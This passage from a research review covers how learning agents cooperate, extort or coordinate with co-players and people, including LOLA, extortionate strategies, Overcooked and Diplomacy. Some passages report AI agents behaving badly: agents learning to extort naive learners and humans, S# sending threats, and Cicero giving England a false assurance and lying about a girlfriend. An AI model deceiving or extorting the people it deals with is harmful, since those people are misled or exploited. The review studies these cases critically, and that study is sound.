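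Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a version of the game where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat in 81% of cases. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, whereas naive learners again took coins regardless of colour.

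The LOLA agents had access to their co-player's policy parameters. When they had to estimate those parameters from behaviour, the share of the coins they collected in the Coins game that were their own colour fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes that the co-player takes a single naive learning step, which is false even when the co-player is another LOLA agent.

### Returning favours and harms

Reciprocators, which Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, introduced, need no model of how the co-player learns. They get a bonus for treating a co-player as it has treated them. The method measures an action's influence by comparing the other player's expected long-run payoff after that action with the average over the actions the agent might have taken instead. It then keeps a running balance:

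$$B_t=B_{t-1}+I_t^{\text{received}}-I_t^{\text{exerted}},\qquad \text{bonus}_t=B_{t-1}\cdot I_t^{\text{exerted}}$$

Suppose the balance is 1.5, so the Reciprocator owes its co-player a favour. The co-player cooperates this round, and the Reciprocator has been cooperating half the time. Looking at this round alone, cooperating gives the co-player 3 instead of an average of 1.5. The bonus is this gain times the balance, or 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Defecting leaves the co-player 1.5 below average, so the bonus is −2.25. The Reciprocator's total is 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 for cooperating and 5 − 2.25 = 2.75 for defecting. With a balance of −1.5, the bonuses swap signs and defecting gives the higher total. The influence reward that Jaques and colleagues used did not distinguish help from harm.

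Zhou and colleagues paired several kinds of learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, again with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. One of them, M-FOS, learns how to steer a co-player's learning by training over many complete runs of it.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
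| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Reciprocator | Naive | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.65 | −1.88 |

A Reciprocator brought a naive learner close to full cooperation and took almost no advantage of the learner. M-FOS got a much higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given it, while its naive co-player got barely more than it would have from mutual defection.

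In Coins, pairs of Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for LOLA agents that estimated each other's parameters. However, Reciprocators can temporarily stop cooperating. In one run of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive co-player became so predictable that its measured influence fell towards zero. This shrank the bonus, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the co-player until the balance shifted and cooperation returned. The method also requires the agent to observe everyone's actions and payoffs, and Zhou and colleagues chose the weight on the bonus by hand.

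### Taking the co-player's seat

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed the need to see the co-player's payoffs. Their agent learns a function Q that estimates the long-run payoff from both players' actions, and a separate model that predicts how the co-player will respond. For its cooperative policy, it uses

$$Q^C=Q(s,a_i,a_j)+\alpha\,Q(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

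The second term estimates what the agent would earn if it had taken the co-player's predicted action â and the co-player had taken the agent's. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose α is 1 and the agent expects cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4. The defecting policy subtracts the second term, so it favors lowering the co-player's payoff as well as raising the agent's own.

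The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a tally of how much less the co-player's actions benefit the agent than a cooperator's would have. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent plays the defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the tally and returns to the cooperative policy.

An agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a PPO learner, which earned 3.7. With switching, the combined payoff came close to the maximum, even when both agents were learning from scratch:

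| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO agents | Switching agent and PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 16.8 |

(In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other.)

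Punishment was less useful in a small two-player version of Clean Up. The switching agent tried to zap its PPO co-player about 60,000 times during training, roughly twice as often as an agent that never switched. The co-player cleaned somewhat more, but the total payoff averaged 16, compared with 18 without switching and 14 for two PPO agents. Results varied so much between the five runs that this ranking is uncertain. An agent that doesn't clean also hurts itself, so the problem was partly one of coordination, which retaliation doesn't solve.

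The method works only for two players who have the same actions and rank the game's outcomes in the same way, though the sizes of their payoffs can differ. The swapped-seat estimate would not fit a person who wants something else from the interaction.

### Extortion

M-FOS's high score against a naive learner illustrates the main danger of shaping. If an agent can teach a co-player that cooperation pays, it can also teach it to accept a bad deal. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, worked out how far this can go. They proved that player X can choose a policy, using only the result of the previous round, that enforces the relation

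$$s_X-P=\chi\,(s_Y-P)$$

Here s is a player's average score, P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. X's gain over mutual defection is χ times Y's, whatever Y does.

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a χ of 3, one such policy is:

| Last round | Chance that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 (50%) |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
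| Both defected | 0 |

If Y always cooperates, X still defects in 4 out of 11 rounds, and X averages 3.73 while Y averages 1.91. If Y always defects, both get 1. Y therefore earns most by cooperating fully, although X's gain over 1 is three times Y's (2.73 versus 0.91). Y can't change this ratio by remembering more rounds. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family as these extortionate policies and is the fair case, where χ is 1.

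Press and Dyson simulated co-players (Y) that improved their own score in small steps, and in every run Y ended up giving X its maximum score. To avoid this, Y has to realise that X might change its policy. Y can then refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that X will settle for less. But if X's policy is fixed, refusing only hurts Y further.

### People facing extortionate programs

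In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs without being told their opponent was a program. Two programs were extortionate, one of them with a χ of 3. The other two were generous: they encouraged cooperation but were not designed to earn more than the student.

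The extortionate programs earned more than their human co-players on average, but less than the generous programs did. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and 67.7% with generous programs. By the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion had stopped cooperating altogether. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. Over half of all participants later said concern for equality had affected their decisions.

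The resistance depended on how long people played and whether they knew they were playing a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test on 256 students with the strong versions of both kinds of program, over 60 or 500 rounds. When students did not know they were playing a computer, the generous program did better at both lengths. When they knew, the two programs did equally well over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortioner averaged 2.94 per round and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated with the two at similar rates, and by the last 60 rounds the extortioner was averaging 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

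Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to work out which behaviour earns them more. Another explanation, based on Press and Dyson's argument, is that refusing makes sense as a way to change the other side's behaviour, and students may have doubted that they could change a program's. Either way, telling people that they faced a machine didn't protect them from this kind of exploitation, and over a long game it helped the machine.

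People also extort each other when circumstances favour it. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants could replace a co-player. Those who used extortion earned 27.1 cents, while their weaker co-players earned 16.1. Equally powerful participants who didn't use extortion earned 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. When a company's agent deals with a customer who has nowhere else to go, the situation is closer to the replacement experiment than to a game between equals.

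### Does mutual extortion lead to cooperation?

It is puzzling that two LOLA agents cooperate when shaping a naive learner leads to extortion. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain that each agent is both shaping the other and being shaped by it. An agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them, which requires rewarding their cooperation at least some of the time. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Training only with other learning-aware agents isn't enough, because without naive learners nothing pulls the agents away from mutual defection.

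Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the same effect. Their agents use sequence models, neural networks that take in the whole history of a game. During a game, an agent's parameters stay fixed, but its behaviour changes quickly as it observes its co-player, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the parameters more slowly, between games.

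In one study, learning agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed policies. The agents weren't told which kind of co-player they had, and they learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when the researchers removed the fixed policies or when an agent knew from the start whom it faced. In both cases, the agents no longer needed to adapt to their co-player during the game, so a co-player could not shape them.

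Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed policies, and it learned to work out the best response during a game.
2. They froze its parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative within a game, and training across games then reinforced this.

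The last step requires both sides to adapt. Two of Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners would end up defecting against each other, since neither ever cooperates after mutual defection.

In the second step, only one agent could shape the other. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, but it could not learn across games that adapting this way lowered its own payoff. The other agent could therefore extort it, with no pressure towards a fair split. A person dealing with a company's agent may be in a similar position, because the person adapts during one conversation while the company trains its agent on thousands. People can still push back by refusing unfair deals, as the students in Hilbe and colleagues' study did, and an agent that continued to train on their responses might learn that extortion lowers its payoff. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this pressure can fade when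 people know they are dealing with a machine and play for long enough.

The weakness can also work against the agent. Like the frozen agent, a deployed language model typically adapts without changing its parameters, using what it reads in a conversation. Someone who could practise against it might learn to extort it, and its principal would bear the loss. Weis and colleagues suggest that training language models with varied co-players could produce cooperation, but their evidence comes from small networks playing one two-player game.

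### Reciprocity with simple messages

People won't play thousands of rounds while an agent learns to reciprocate. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, addressed this with S++, an algorithm that chooses among ready-made strategies instead of learning one from scratch. It works out the strategies from a description of the game. Some propose a particular split and punish a co-player who deviates from it, some propose a split without punishing, and one protects against the worst case. S++ repeats three steps:

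1. It discards any strategy whose best expected payoff is below its aspiration level, which is the average payoff it currently considers achievable.
2. It picks one of the remaining strategies and follows it for a few rounds.
3. It moves the aspiration level towards the payoff it actually received.

Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms across a wide range of two-player games, and only S++ ranked near the top on every measure. It began cooperating with copies of itself within relatively few rounds. When it played with people, however, both players cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did not consistently cooperate with each other either.

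The researchers then built a new version, S#, that could send and respond to phrases from a fixed list, such as "Let's cooperate", before each round. Sending a message carried no penalty and did not commit the player to anything. In three studies, 220 participants played 472 games. In the last study, participants were not told whether they were playing with a person or a program. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation there, both between two people and between a person and S#. Participants thought S# was human about as often as they thought each other were.

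Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than pairs of people did. People often defected after cooperation was established, which usually left them worse off, and some broke their promises. S# based its messages on the strategy it was about to follow, so its actions usually matched them. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if people had behaved the same way.

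S# sent significantly more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. S++, the algorithm that chooses S#'s moves, also exploits weaker learners. In Chicken, it first tried to bully a copy of itself and turned to fair strategies only when that failed. Against a simpler learning algorithm, the bullying worked and S++ kept doing it.

The games had two players, who both knew all the payoffs. The follow-up study *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that the algorithm often fails to establish cooperation with people without messages. When it can't explain its punishments, people may find them hard to tell from selfishness, and a person who responds by defecting can trigger another punishment.

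## Choosing whom the agent trains with

A designer can change how an agent behaves by choosing its practice partners, without changing its reward or the rules of the game. The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiments, for example, learned to cooperate only when they met a mixture of co-players. The easiest partner to provide is a copy of the agent itself, an approach called self-play. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess, but it often produces poor teammates.

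### What self-play guarantees in a zero-sum game

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v, the average payoff that player 1 can secure however well player 2 plays:

$$v=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy for player 1 earns on average at least the game's value, v, against any opponent, even one that plays nothing like the copies the player trained with. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, and a player who picks each option with probability one third averages 0 against everyone.

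In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small games to show why this fails to carry over to teamwork. In the zero-sum game, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the other game, both players receive the same payoff, so the agent heads for the branch containing the best joint result, 8. The person again makes a mistake, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game. Mistakes that help the agent when the person is an opponent hurt both players when they are teammates, especially if the agent's plan didn't allow for them.

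Self-play also supplies better practice in zero-sum games than in cooperative ones. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that each improvement in the agent gives its copy a new weakness to exploit, so the agent keeps meeting new situations. Two cooperating copies have no reason to try anything else once they have found a way of working together that neither can improve alone.

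### Strong Go programs that lose to weak play

The guarantee applies to equilibrium strategies, and a trained network only approximates one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned mainly through self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

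Its best-known trick is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the trick and beat the program without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and changing the network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. Copies of a strong program probably rarely steer each other into such positions, so high average strength is poor evidence of how the program will do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

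### Two conventions, equally good

Cooperation can fail even when both players have learned perfectly. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and each passes on the left or on the right. Each gets 1 if they choose the same side, and 0 if they block each other.

| | Other passes on the left | Other passes on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Pass on the right | 0 | 1 |

If the other player chooses left with probability p, going left earns p and going right earns 1 − p. When p is above one half, a learner shifts towards left, its copy does the same, and the pair ends up always passing on the left. If chance puts p below one half early in training, the pair ends up always passing on the right instead, and it earns a perfect score of 1 in both cases.

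Two agents from separate training runs choose the same side half the time, so they score 0.5 on average. If 90% of people pass on the right, an agent that happened to learn left scores an average of 0.1 with them. A player can guarantee an average of 0.5 with any partner by tossing a coin, which is half the score that players with a shared convention get.

In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, it doesn't matter which equilibrium each player learned, because the two players' strategies still form an equilibrium when they come from different equilibria.

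In mixed-motive games, players also have conflicting interests over which convention to use. In Chicken, for example, two agents that have each learned to play with a partner that gives way will both defect and get 0.

Real conventions can be much stranger than a choice of sides. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

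### Avoiding conventions nobody could guess

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. "Zero-shot" coordination means working with a new partner without any practice together. Their method, Other-Play, trains an agent with a copy whose view of the game has been scrambled by a random relabelling φ, chosen from those that leave the game itself unchanged:

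$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\bigr]$$

Here J is the pair's expected payoff. In the corridor, φ swaps left and right half the time, so a private agreement to go left fails half the time. Suppose the players have a third option, meeting at a doorway, which gives each of them 0.9 if both choose it. Ordinary self-play will usually settle on left or right because either can give a payoff of 1. Under Other-Play, left and right give 0.5 on average, while the doorway still gives 0.9 because relabelling never swaps it with another option. Two strangers who reason this way will both pick the doorway.

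In a preliminary test with people, Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agent scored higher on average than a leading self-play agent. But Other-Play requires a list of the game's symmetries and doesn't account for customs from outside the game. Without the doorway, it still averages 0.5 in a country where nearly everyone passes on the right. A robot would have to learn that norm from pedestrians.

### Learning a model of people

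Most tests with human partners use Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens for such tests. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and block each other unless they go the same way. In Counter Circuit, they do best by passing onions across a central counter.

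Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. Using behaviour cloning, they trained a network on these games to predict a person's next action from the current situation. They then trained a PPO agent with this network as its partner. The agent learned to earn as much reward as possible alongside this human-like partner, rather than to imitate people itself.

In the test, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, partly because people adapted to the self-play agents and compensated for them. In Coordination Ring, those agents acted as if traffic flowed one way and kept colliding with people until the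 people gave way.

The cloned model predicted people very poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and training with it helped least in those two kitchens.

Carroll and colleagues also raised another possible explanation. A partner cloned from human play behaves more erratically than a copy of the agent, so the agent may have benefited from seeing more situations, whether or not the partner resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchens. Later results have made this explanation look much more plausible than it did in 2019.

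### Partners of differing skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results with no recordings of people in training at all. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works like this:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random start.
2. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and finished.
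3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to score well with them.

Agents trained in separate runs learn different conventions, and their early versions stand in for partners who are clumsy or still learning. The partners are fixed, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The agent did much better when its training partners included clumsy ones as well as finished ones. When its partner was a model trained to imitate human play, the team made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had trained only with finished partners. With an untrained partner, the team made 8.6 deliveries, compared with 1.0. Adding partners from more training runs helped up to about 32 runs, after which the gains were small.

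Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with changing partners, and say which partner they preferred after every two games. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made the most deliveries overall, and people preferred it to every alternative. The preference was clearest against the self-play agent and only just significant against an agent trained with a cloned human model (p = 0.047).

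People scored about the same with the human-model agent as with one from a group of agents that had all trained together, but when asked, they clearly preferred the human-model agent. Several comments were about whether partners got out of the way or stood stuck until the person moved.

Human data may still be useful despite this result, because the competing model learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the approaches again in a harder kitchen, where cooks could make onion or tomato soup. There, the agent trained with a cloned human model did better than the standard methods based on simulated partners.

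Varying the partners' skill also doesn't vary their preferences. Every partner in Fictitious Co-Play, skilled or not, tries to maximise the game's own reward. An agent trained this way can therefore cope with many levels of skill and still spoil the plan of a competent person who wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who likes making tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and added onions to the tomatoes, which produced a worthless mixture.

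### Generating harder partners

One way to make training partners more varied is to train them to score well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, which pushes them towards different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained this way, CoMeDi, with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It was the only one of four agents whose teams scored above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

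Rewarding partners for working badly with others can backfire. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) describes partners that learn a secret handshake, cooperate with anyone who completes it and sabotage everyone else. An agent that trains with them learns to handle saboteurs instead of ordinary people with different habits.

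Liang and colleagues trained a generative model on recorded games, representing each partner's style as a point in a space of styles. Instead of using a fixed set of partners, they drew new ones from that space, including blends of the originals. Eighty people tested the agents in two kitchens. In the harder one, the best agent trained directly with simulated partners scored 64, while the agent trained with generated partners based on the same population scored 88. Adding a small amount of human data and drawing styles close to it gave the best scores in both kitchens.

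The generator can't produce behavior that is missing from its data. CoMeDi's partners never used tomatoes in the harder kitchen, because a cook making onion soup and a cook making tomato soup can together ruin a pot. The partners generated from CoMeDi's games never used tomatoes either.

Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT, searches the same kind of space for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. It chooses partner P to maximise the agent C's regret:

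$$\text{Regret}(P,C)=V(P,P)-V(P,C)$$

A partner that scores 100 with its own copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent has something to learn from it. A partner that scores 0 with everyone has a regret of 0 and is not chosen for training. Choosing partners by regret alone would still reward the secret handshake, since a saboteur can score very well with its copy. GOAT prevents this by freezing the generator, which was trained only on cooperative play. In live games with people, GOAT outperformed five earlier methods.

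### Many kitchens instead of many partners

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked comes from clashing conventions. They trained ten agents separately in self-play, and ten more that started each game from a situation taken from games between mismatched agents. No agent trained with another agent's policy. The table shows each group's average scores when its agents played with copies of themselves and with other agents in the group.

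| Kitchen | Ordinary: copy | Ordinary: stranger | Varied starts: copy | Varied starts: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Scores with strangers more than doubled in two of the three kitchens. Much of the failure therefore came from unfamiliar situations, as it probably did in Go. An agent that could make soup could still fail just because its partner stood in an odd place. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. That is a little strong for Coordination Ring, where the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers fell only from 118 to 71.

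Their new version of the game hides some information, such as the recipe, from one of the cooks. Seeing more situations was no longer enough. Other-Play improved some scores, but every method struggled when partners had to work out a convention during the game.

Jha and colleagues carried out the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained an agent in self-play on kitchens from a random generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them, and kept the five standard kitchens out of training. When paired with unfamiliar partners in 100 new kitchens, agents trained in just one kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored 0, while the agent trained in many kitchens could still deliver soup.

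Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The many-kitchens agent scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, even though Fictitious Co-Play had trained in those kitchens and the many-kitchens agent had not. It scored lower than E3T, another single-kitchen method, but people rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable. It also bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent loses some points by getting out of people's way, and loses more by following a person's lead when that person has a poor plan.

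Agents trained in varied kitchens still develop some conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that agents from separate many-kitchens runs behaved differently in the same position. When holding an onion below a pot, some tended to walk left and others to turn towards the pot. In a simple foraging game with new partners and new goal locations, a many-kitchens agent scored about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners.

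That combined method first trains a population of many-kitchens agents, keeps early and late versions of each, and then trains a new agent with all of them across many kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's actions. Its behaviour depended on the partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot, relying on the partner to help fill it, but with a beginner it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play one game with each of six agents. The new agent had the highest average score, and people rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than the other five.

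The studies by Liang, Chaudhary, Jha, Zhang and their colleagues share two authors, so they are not four independent confirmations. But *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), by a separate group, Kang, Lee and colleagues, also reports that varied partners often aren't enough. The group blocked off some of a game's states to create varied virtual environments, and found that this helped with human partners too.

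### Diplomacy: staying close to human play

Both cooks in Overcooked receive the same points for delivering a soup. Du and colleagues note that in a mixed-motive game, a stranger may not share the agent's goal.

The board game Diplomacy has become the main test. Seven players command the European powers of the early twentieth century and try to capture a majority of the supply centres on the map. Everyone moves at once, and there are no dice. Players can rarely advance without another player's support, but no rule requires them to keep their promises.

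*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent by self-play alone for a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. In a two-player variant, which is zero-sum, the agent reached superhuman strength. In the seven-player game, it learned a style of play incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. The algorithm was much the same in both cases, and the difference is what we would expect from the corridor example. The seven-player game has several equilibria, and skill at one is of limited use when everyone else is playing another.

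Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) keep the agent near human play with a penalty, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Let τ be a policy that imitates people. The agent maximises

$$U_i(\pi)=u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where u is the expected payoff and the KL divergence measures how far the agent's policy is from the human one. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best response is

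$$\pi_i(a)\propto\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$$

A large λ gives plain imitation, and a λ near zero gives ordinary self-play. Suppose people in the corridor pass on the right 90% of the time, but the agent's copy has come to always pass on the left. With λ at 0.5, the weight for left is 0.1 × e² = 0.74 and the weight for right is 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9. The agent goes right 55% of the time even though its copy goes left, so training leads back to the human convention. With λ at 0.1, the weight for left is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, while the weight for right is still 0.9, so the agent almost always goes left with its copy. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh what the agent would gain by matching its copy.

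Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this penalty throughout training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, two versions of their agent scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games. The agents could stay close to human play and still exceed the average human level because they could choose the best of the moves that people might plausibly make.

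### Cicero and the dispute over deception

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) describes Cicero, which extended this approach to the full game, including negotiation. One part of the program predicts what the other players will do, given the conversation so far, and plans moves under a penalty like the one above. A language model trained on messages from human games then writes messages to fit the planned moves, and filters remove messages that make no sense or would reveal too much.

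Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Meta's team had tried to make Cicero honest by tying its messages to moves it planned, and described the messages as largely truthful. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute this in their survey of examples, *AI deception*. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed this promise. In another game, it explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with a girlfriend.

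Much of the disagreement is about what counts as deceiving. Cicero makes a new plan every turn, and nothing binds it to what it said before. A message can match the plan when Cicero sends it and be worthless a turn later, which Meta's team could fairly call a change of plan. That defence doesn't fit the North Sea case, where Cicero made its agreement with Germany before its promise to England. Whether or not the program intended anything, England acted on a false assurance that benefited Cicero, and that is what matters to the person who was misled.

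It is less clear that deception won Cicero its games. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games between people and Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, and found that the program consistently outplayed people through strategy but was limited at persuasion and deception. Cicero also shows a weakness in keeping an agent close to human play. The penalty pulls the agent towards whatever people do, including behaviour a designer would rather leave out. People lie in Diplomacy, for example, and a model that learns from their messages learns what those lies sound like.

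### How good are the simulated people?

Several of these methods depend on a model of people, which can match their average behaviour without matching any individual's. Imagine that half the people in a building always pass on the left and the other half always pass on the right. A cloned model with no memory will randomly go left half the time. An agent that trains with this model scores 0.5 on average whatever it does, so training gives it no incentive to remember which side a person took last time. With the real residents, it could have scored 1 from its second meeting with each person onwards.

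Carroll and colleagues' model had this limitation. It had no memory and did not adapt, whereas the people in their study learned their partner's habits within a game. Testing against a cloned model has a related problem. Agents that trained with a similar model can learn to exploit its quirks and get scores they wouldn't get with people, so Liang and colleagues refused to use a cloned model to judge such agents.

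Another option is to base the stand-in on psychology. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate people with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains and small probabilities count for too much. With their typical settings, a gain of 10 is worth 10^0.88 = 7.6 and a loss of 10 is worth −2.25 × 7.6 = −17.1. They played these simulated people against ordinary payoff-maximising learners in games where each player has two actions. No humans took part, and they say the model isn't meant to predict what people will do.

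*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) builds physical limits into the simulated partners instead. In its game, one player fires a spacecraft's main engine and the other fires its side thrusters, and neither can land it alone. The simulated partners react after a typical delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds, need time to recover between actions, and don't notice small changes in speed or tilt.

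Preliminary evidence suggests that these partners play more like people than unrestricted agents do. Agents that trained with 45 of them did as well with unfamiliar simulated partners as the strongest alternatives. When Simmons and colleagues published in October 2026, they had designed but not yet run a study with human players to check whether rankings based on simulated partners also hold with people.

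## How people treat cooperative and selfish machines

Even when an agent scores well with people, researchers may not know how those people would treat it if they could profit at its expense. Their treatment may depend on what the machine does, whether they know it is a machine, and whether they can talk with it. Ordinary encounters mix these influences, so researchers use social dilemmas to vary them separately.

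### What the machine does

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins with learning agents. Selfish agents, trained with an SVO target of 0°, learned to grab every coin, while prosocial agents, trained with a target of 45°, learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each by randomly replacing half of its actions.

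In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute games, three with each agent, and earned $0.10 per point. They rated each agent's warmth and competence, and after every two games they said which agent they preferred. People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably in part because it took fewer of their coins.

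Ratings of warmth and competence predicted people's preferences between agents better than people's own scores did, and adding the ratings to the scores improved the prediction. When two agents seemed equally warm, people tended to prefer the one they considered less competent, which McKee and colleagues had not expected.

The same pattern appeared among 99 people who played with 2 points added to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In the last study, 301 people each played once with one agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. People who had rated the agent as warmer were more likely to choose to play with it again, but how competent they thought it was made no reliable difference.

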